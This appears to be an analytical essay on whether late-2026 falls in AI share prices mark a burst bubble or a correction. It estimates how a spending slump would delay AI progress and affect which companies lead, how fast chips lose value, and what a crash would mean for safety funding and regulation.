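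Both views can be right about different companies. A bubble may have burst in memory chips and rented computing while Alphabet and Microsoft go through an ordinary correction. Nobody can know until companies report later earnings, but some data should give an early indication.

| What to watch | If a bubble has burst | If this is a correction | Latest figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from people and businesses that use AI | Stalls across the industry | Keeps growing, even if some companies lose ground | OpenAI flat since the end of September |
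| Forecasts of hyperscalers' earnings | Fall after share prices | Hold up | Earnings broadly in line with expectations |
| Capital expenditure for 2027 | Companies cancel projects because lenders refuse | Companies choose to slow down | Over $1.2 trillion forecast in September |
| Cost of borrowing for AI companies | Keeps rising relative to government debt | Settles | Oracle paying about 6.9% for ten years in September |

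Capital expenditure is the easiest of these to misread because the reason for a cut matters more than its size. If hyperscalers spend less, their free cash flow improves at once, and the investment manager Richard Saperstein thinks slower spending would prolong the boom. But the same cut would be disastrous for a chipmaker with outstanding guarantees.

OpenAI's figures alone also don't show whether demand for computing is still growing, because its customers may have moved to Anthropic or to cheap open models. Anthropic now has to publish quarterly accounts, so investors will soon be able to add the two companies' revenues together, which they could not do during the boom.

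The rent on older chips would be even better evidence. The industry is healthy if a three-year-old chip rents for much less than a new one only because the new one does more work for the same electricity, but it has built too much if new and old chips both sit idle. In the telecom boom, investors did not get a comparable figure for fibre until 2002, after most of the losses had happened.

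## What an investment crash would mean for AI forecasts

AI shares have already crashed in one large market. China's STAR50 index of leading AI and chip companies fell 40% in less than four months, a loss of about $480 billion, according to The Straits Times' *In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (2026). Over the same period, Chinese AI was gaining customers around the world, according to Baker's *After the AI Bubble Crashes* (2026). Baker's figures come from OpenRouter, a service through which programmers use many companies' models, so they may not hold for other customers. Still, anyone who judged Chinese AI's progress by the index would have got the direction wrong. CNA's *Has China's AI bubble burst?* (2026) reports that analysts do not think the crash necessarily threatens the country's wider AI ambitions.

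Forecasters often treat three questions as one: what AI shares will be worth, how fast AI will improve, and which companies will lead. In the dot-com years, these questions had very different answers. Home broadband kept spreading while the Nasdaq collapsed, and Amazon became a dominant firm although its shares had fallen 94%.

The three questions are connected mainly through money. *Finance and AI Timelines*, an essay posted on the online forum LessWrong, argues that Wall Street's implied forecast will have an important influence on events. If investors withdraw, AI developers can buy less computing power, and progress may slow.

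### Todd's argument and a reply

In 2024 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued that a crash in AI shares was quite likely at some point and would modestly delay AI. A fall of 50% might push back his estimate for *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, by a couple of years. This is partly because startups without revenue would struggle to raise money, and partly because lower share prices might mean that investors expected businesses to adopt AI more slowly. Todd also thought shares could crash while AI kept improving, for example if AI revenue merely failed to double in a year.

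A reader replied that a crash could slow AI much more than the dot-com bust slowed the internet. AI improves because developers use more computing and hire more researchers every year, and both need investment to keep growing. The reader contrasted this with the iPhone, which was not limited by a shortage of money, since Apple held more than $250 billion in cash in 2017 and had no good way to invest it.

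*Trends in AI* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Internet use could keep growing after 2000 on networks that companies had already built, but an AI developer whose budget stays the same loses most of the growth in computing that it is used to.

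Todd agreed that a large and lasting fall in investment would slow AI a lot, but gave two reasons to expect less damage. First, the hyperscalers' revenue doesn't depend much on the business cycle, so their shares could crash without them cutting investment much. Todd conceded that this was less convincing than in 2024, because the companies now borrow more and spend more of what they earn. Second, past investment has already "baked in" much of the growth in computing, so a cut might take a couple of years to have an effect. That delay fits Epoch AI's estimate that the largest data centres take about two years to build. The reader accepted this second point and became less worried about a spiral in which weaker models attract less money, which leads to even weaker models.

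### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how such a delay might add up. It uses *effective compute*, the computing used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Suppose, for illustration, that each year higher spending multiplies effective compute by 2, cheaper hardware by 1.4 and better algorithms by 3, for a combined factor of 8.4.

If spending stays flat for two years, developers miss two doublings and end up with a quarter of the effective compute they would have had. The delay is the time that normal growth would take to make up the difference:

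$$\text{delay in years} = \frac{\ln(\text{factor lost})}{\ln(\text{normal yearly growth})}.$$

With a fourfold loss and growth of 8.4 times a year, the delay is 0.65 years, or about eight months. A slump might also slow research on algorithms. If the yearly contribution from algorithms falls from a factor of 3 to a factor of 2, the total loss is a factor of 9 and the delay is about one year.

Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter across the industry grows 2.5-fold a year and performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold, so spending on chips must be growing about 1.7-fold a year. By the same estimates, spending on the largest training runs grows twice as fast.

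| | Illustrative | All AI chips | Largest training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth from spending | ×2 | ×1.7 | ×3.5 |
| Growth from cheaper hardware | ×1.4 | ×1.49 | ×1.49 |
| Growth from better algorithms | ×3 | ×3 | ×3 |
| Total yearly growth | ×8.4 | ×7.5 | ×15.6 |
| Factor lost after two flat years | 4 | 2.8 | 12 |
| Delay | 0.65 years | 0.5 years | 0.9 years |
| Factor lost if algorithms also slow to ×2 | 9 | 6.3 | 28 |
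| Delay | 1.0 years | 0.9 years | 1.2 years |

The figure for algorithms is the least certain. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated a threefold yearly gain after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, but they measured the cost of running models, not of training them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two other estimates close to threefold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance of between twofold and fiftyfold. Faster progress in algorithms shortens the delay, because spending then contributes less of the total gain. With a tenfold yearly gain, the 0.9 years in the last column becomes 0.6.

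### If better algorithms need more computing

The example treats algorithms and spending as separate, which may be its biggest mistake, because some algorithmic improvements help more at larger scales. Epoch AI cites experiments comparing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a small training run and 26 times as efficient in one with thirty times as much computing. Part of the apparently steady progress in algorithms may therefore come from using a few good ideas at ever larger scales, and that part would stop if computing stopped growing.

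Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled a closer connection. They used the *time horizon*, a measure from the evaluation group METR: the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. In their model, researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need computing. If $A$ is the efficiency of algorithms and $E$ is the computing that goes into experiments, then after a short adjustment

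$$\frac{d\log A}{dt} = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,\frac{d\log E}{dt}.$$

Here $\lambda$ measures how much additional computing helps research, and $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Algorithms and the time horizon therefore both improve at rates proportional to the growth rate of computing. If computing grows half as fast, the time horizon does too. When the model also includes human researchers, the time horizon's growth slows by about 45% instead of 50%.

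This model roughly doubles the delay when applied to the illustrative figures. Computing grows 2.8-fold in a normal year but 1.4-fold with flat spending, which is about a third of the usual pace on a logarithmic scale. Two flat years would bring about eight months of normal progress, a delay of 1.35 years. The same method gives a delay of 1.1 years for all AI chips and 1.5 years for the largest training runs.

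Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share algorithms but were trained with different amounts of computing. Time horizons rose with computing roughly as the model predicts, though the researchers don't consider two families decisive. They also applied the model to OpenAI's spending plans, in which spending growth slows from about 2028 without any crash. AI that can do month-long tasks with 50% reliability would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. A lasting slowdown would therefore delay AI progress far more than a two-year pause.

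### What the calculation leaves out

If spending on chips stopped growing, developers would still add new chips every year and could keep using the old ones. Assuming that hardware kept getting cheaper and no chips wore out, the world's total AI computing power would grow about 3.2-fold in two years, compared with 6.25-fold on the present trend. The shortfall would be a factor of 1.9 instead of the 2.8 in the table.

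Leading developers could also take a larger share of the world's AI computing. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of it in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Raising their share from 25% to 50% would double their computing even if nobody bought another chip. They would need money to rent the extra computing, but rents would probably be low in a slump.

Spending might also fall instead of staying flat. After the telecom boom, investment dropped by half. In the illustrative case, halving spending and keeping it there for two years loses a factor of 8, which is a delay of about one year even if algorithms improve as fast as before.

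A crash would set AI progress back less if growth in computing power was about to slow anyway. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts a slowdown because larger projects take longer and investors will want to see returns before committing more. Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (July 2026) gives a physical reason: by 2030 AI is on track to use a huge fraction of all the chips and memory made, and after that it can no longer grow by taking them from phones and games.

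AI's own contribution to research is the hardest omission to quantify. AI systems already write most of Anthropic's code. If they also find better algorithms, the yearly gain from algorithms could rise during a slump and make up for some of the missing computing. For example, if algorithms improved ninefold a year instead of threefold, the delay from two flat years would fall from 0.65 years to 0.43. But AI systems doing research need computing both to run and to test their ideas. Wiblin thinks that if a company replaced all its staff with AI, its research might only double in speed or might speed up ten or twenty times, and that nobody knows which.

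Kwa identifies a related limit in an analysis of Anthropic's productivity figures. If researchers spend half their time on work other than programming and AI cannot speed up that work, even instant programming can at most double their output. Whitfill and colleagues leave out the possibility that AI research could accelerate without more computing, so their model would overestimate the delay if that happened.

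By these calculations, a two-year pause would delay AI progress by roughly six to eighteen months, slightly less than Todd's estimate of a couple of years. After such a crash, a forecaster who had expected AI to reach some milestone in 2030 should move the date slightly later, but would have no reason to move it by decades.

### Do AI's future leaders already exist?

Seven of the twelve dominant internet firms were in business before the Nasdaq peaked in 2000. The firms that will dominate AI may be even more likely to exist already, because building a leading model costs so much. Google raised $25 million in its main funding round before the peak. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate, and its spending is growing fourfold a year. In a crash, a new rival would have to raise comparable sums while investors were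 withdrawing.

Existing developers also have most of the customers. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in August at a rate of $105 billion a year. No other company devoted to developing models had reached $1 billion in the most recent figures, though Google earns money from AI within a much larger business.

The order among these companies is much less settled. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $1 billion at the start of 2025 to a reported $65 billion at the end of July 2026, which took it past OpenAI. Its lead is smaller than it looks because Anthropic counts everything customers pay when they buy through a cloud company, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Even so, a forecaster who correctly judged in 2024 that the future leaders already existed could easily have named the wrong company to come first.

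The established companies' cash would help them most in a slump. A hyperscaler with a profitable advertising business can keep training models while competitors run out of money, and can buy their unfinished data centres. But several hyperscalers now spend more cash than they generate, so they may have less to spare than their profits suggest. The investor Ruchir Sharma, writing in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2026, expects a crash to eliminate many of the world's roughly 70,000 AI startups and leave a few survivors to continue developing the technology.

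Open models make entry cheaper, because a startup that uses one doesn't have to train its own. *Distillation*, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one, also reduces the cost of catching up. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early small model that kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the computing. But both methods depend on someone else paying for the large model, and companies short of money may stop giving models away.

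A crash would also put engineers out of work and make second-hand computing hardware cheap, which would benefit firms that still had money. After 2000, Google hired engineers laid off by failing companies, which it could afford because it had raised money before the crash. A startup founded during an AI slump would have to compete with Google for the same engineers.

New firms have a better chance in applying AI than in training the largest models. Facebook and Uber became dominant by offering new services to people who already had phones and network connections supplied by other companies. Companies that apply AI could likewise start small, and some of the most valuable may not exist yet. A forecast about "the leading AI companies" should therefore state whether that term covers developers of models or companies that use them.

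Which country will lead in AI is another separate forecast. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that a crash in American AI could speed up China's rise. Since then, Chinese AI shares have crashed first, without an obvious loss of customers, so a crash in either country would not necessarily give the other the lead.

### Chips lose value faster than fibre

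Old AI chips would help new entrants for only a few years after a crash, as the servers of failed dot-coms did. Carriers could keep raising an old cable's capacity by replacing the equipment at its ends, but nobody can upgrade a finished chip that way.

At Epoch AI's rate of improvement of 1.49-fold a year, a dollar spent on new chips buys 3.3 times as much computing after three years and 7.3 times as much after five. If computing power alone set the price, a five-year-old chip would be worth about a seventh of what it cost. The real value could be lower, because older chips use more electricity for the same work.

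Prices during the boom have not followed this pattern. Wiblin reported in July 2026 that many AI chips were still in full use six to eight years after manufacture. The rent for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, had risen by 50% since December 2025, although much better chips were available. This was because demand had grown faster than supply. A chip's useful life therefore depends partly on how scarce computing is, and estimates of it made during a shortage will be too long if demand falls.

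Lenders appear to expect chips to have a shorter life than the buildings that hold them. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes Anthropic's five-year lease on chips and an initial ten-year lease on one of the data centres for them. The data centre lease has options to extend it to twenty years.

Facebook opened almost four years after the Nasdaq's peak. A company that started four years after an AI crash could buy new chips that provide nearly five times as much computing per dollar as those sold before the crash. The old chips would be of little use to it. Buildings and power connections would be more useful, provided their owners rented space to small companies.

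### What one precedent can support

The internet's history provides one case in which a crash preceded the rise of dominant firms. Suppose a forecaster initially considers every frequency of this outcome after a technology crash, from 0% to 100%, equally likely. After one such case, the forecaster's best estimate of the chance that the next crash has the same outcome is 67%, but there is a 90% probability that the underlying frequency lies anywhere between 22% and 97%. The railways and radio add a little evidence, but historians remember them partly because they succeeded.

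Even if dominant firms emerged after every technology stock crash, that would not show whether the dot-com crash helped them. They would have appeared after 2000 whether the crash cleared their way or only delayed them.

A fall in prices is more informative when its cause is known.

| Main cause | What else should happen | Forecast of progress | Forecast of leadership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak demand | Revenue stalls at most AI companies, though models keep improving | Slower for as long as revenue cannot pay for more computing | Companies with other profitable businesses gain |
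| Dear credit | Interest rates rise for borrowers, but AI revenue keeps growing | A delay of about a year, then recovery | Companies that rely on debt fail or sell out |
| Technical limit | Test results flatten even though computing keeps growing | A much longer delay, because more money no longer helps | Cheaper and open models catch up |

The main worry in *When it all comes crashing down* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) was weak demand. It cites the consultancy Bain's estimate that technology companies would need $2 trillion of yearly revenue to pay for the computing they planned, and would probably fall $800 billion short. It also cites signs that large businesses had stopped adopting AI. Revenue then grew even faster, with OpenAI and Anthropic's combined total rising 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026. OpenAI's flat revenue in the autumn has made the worry more reasonable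 again, though OpenAI is only one company. If demand did weaken across the industry, AI progress would slow later, because revenue now pays for much of the computing.

Sharma thinks a crash is most likely to be triggered by expensive credit, as public debt grows and investors in government bonds demand higher interest. This assumes that AI developers depend on borrowing, and the evidence on that has been mixed. Epoch AI concluded in August that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit, since lenders had provided nearly $50 billion for a plan that Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. But The Information describes capital as the main bottleneck, with data centre capacity costing up to $50 billion a gigawatt. Epoch's evidence comes from before the autumn sell-off, so lenders may now be more cautious. A crash caused by expensive credit would change what companies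 can afford, but it would not show that AI is less useful than people thought.

A technical limit would justify the largest change to a forecast of AI progress. Chatham House wrote in December 2025 that language models were reaching a plateau, but later results don't support this claim. Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests of ability, has risen by 14 points a year since the first models that reason step by step appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason this way. Revenue would be a poor early warning of a plateau. Even if models stopped improving tomorrow, You and Bye expect revenue to keep growing for a while, because many people have yet to adopt existing ones.

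Share prices alone are only weak evidence that AI has reached a technical limit. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI will reach one within two years, and thinks a crash is 80% likely if it does and 40% likely if it doesn't. If shares then crash, the chance of a limit rises only from 10% to 18%. These numbers are invented, but the result holds whenever a crash is fairly likely for other reasons. Test results are much better evidence of a limit.

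### Published forecasts of an AI crash

Todd calculated in 2024 that option prices implied about a 15% chance that Nvidia's shares would fall by more than half within a year. Options are contracts whose prices depend on how much traders expect a share to move. In the Wall Street Journal's comparison of November 2026, Nvidia was 48% below its high, which is close to a fall of that size but came more than two years after Todd wrote. Todd suggested that a fall could be triggered if AI revenue failed to double in a year, but this had not happened across the industry when the sell-off began.

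One contributor to an online forum made a much bolder forecast, putting the probability at 80% or more that AI investment would fall sharply and AI shares would crash within five years, with both lasting at least three months. The contributor raised the figure to 90%, returned to 80%, and later gave 70% for the period up to August 2029. The forecast has not yet come true, because companies were still planning to spend more on AI in 2027 than in 2026. But almost three years remain, and the sell-off has made a crash in AI shares look more likely.

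Most public warnings give neither a probability nor a date, so nobody can score their accuracy. In early October 2026 the hedge fund founder Ray Dalio called AI a typical bubble close to bursting, while the investor Mike Novogratz said the mania had not peaked. The Nasdaq reached its record that month and has been lower since. Dalio looks right for now, but two months of falling prices are not enough to settle who was right.

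A useful forecast would give separate probabilities for a 40% fall in a named share index, a fall in yearly capital expenditure, and slower progress on a named test of AI ability. The forum forecast combined the first two. If shares crash but investment keeps growing, the forecast will count as wrong even though its author correctly expected the crash.

### Money for AI safety and the politics of regulation

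A crash could reduce funding for research on the dangers of AI because many donors' wealth depends on AI shares. Todd believed that Good Ventures, a foundation that supports such work, still held shares in Meta, and that other donors had stakes in Anthropic. Shares outside AI would probably fall too, so selling AI shares would not fully protect a donor. Todd expected funding to tighten noticeably, though less than in 2023, and advised organisations to plan for it.

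Anthropic's listing in November 2026 makes this more important. Donors who hold stakes in Anthropic now have a public price for them and will be able to sell once any lock-up ends. Anthropic's shares have so far held up better than most AI shares, so the sell-off may have hurt these donors less than one would expect from the indexes.

Some donors deliberately hold AI shares, a strategy called *mission hedging*. If AI advances quickly, their shares rise and they have more to give when the need is greatest. If it stalls, they have less to give but more time. The strategy works only if share prices follow progress. In a crash caused by expensive credit, donors might lose half their money while AI progress was delayed by only a year. In China, AI shares have recently fallen while AI use has grown, a combination that could leave mission hedgers with less to give as the need increases.

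A crash might also make AI harder to regulate. Todd expected that people who had warned about AI would look like alarmists who had fallen for a bubble, and that governments would feel less urgency for some years. *What happens if we have another AI winter* makes a similar argument about an *AI winter*, a period when funding and interest dry up. It also argues that a winter probably wouldn't change the leading companies' aims. These companies set out to build AI that matches people at most kinds of work, and they might do so in 2040 instead of 2030.

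A crash could also lead to stricter AI rules, because companies short of money have less to spend on lobbying and a public that has lost savings may support regulation. Governments tightened regulation after 2000, but the new rules covered company accounts and managers, because those had failed. After an AI crash, legislators would probably start with hidden leases, suppliers' guarantees and, as Baker's demand for "no bailouts" suggests, who should bear the losses. Rules on these matters would not make a powerful model safer. If a crash delayed AI by one year but delayed safety rules by three, governments would be less prepared when the technology arrived than they would have been without a crash.
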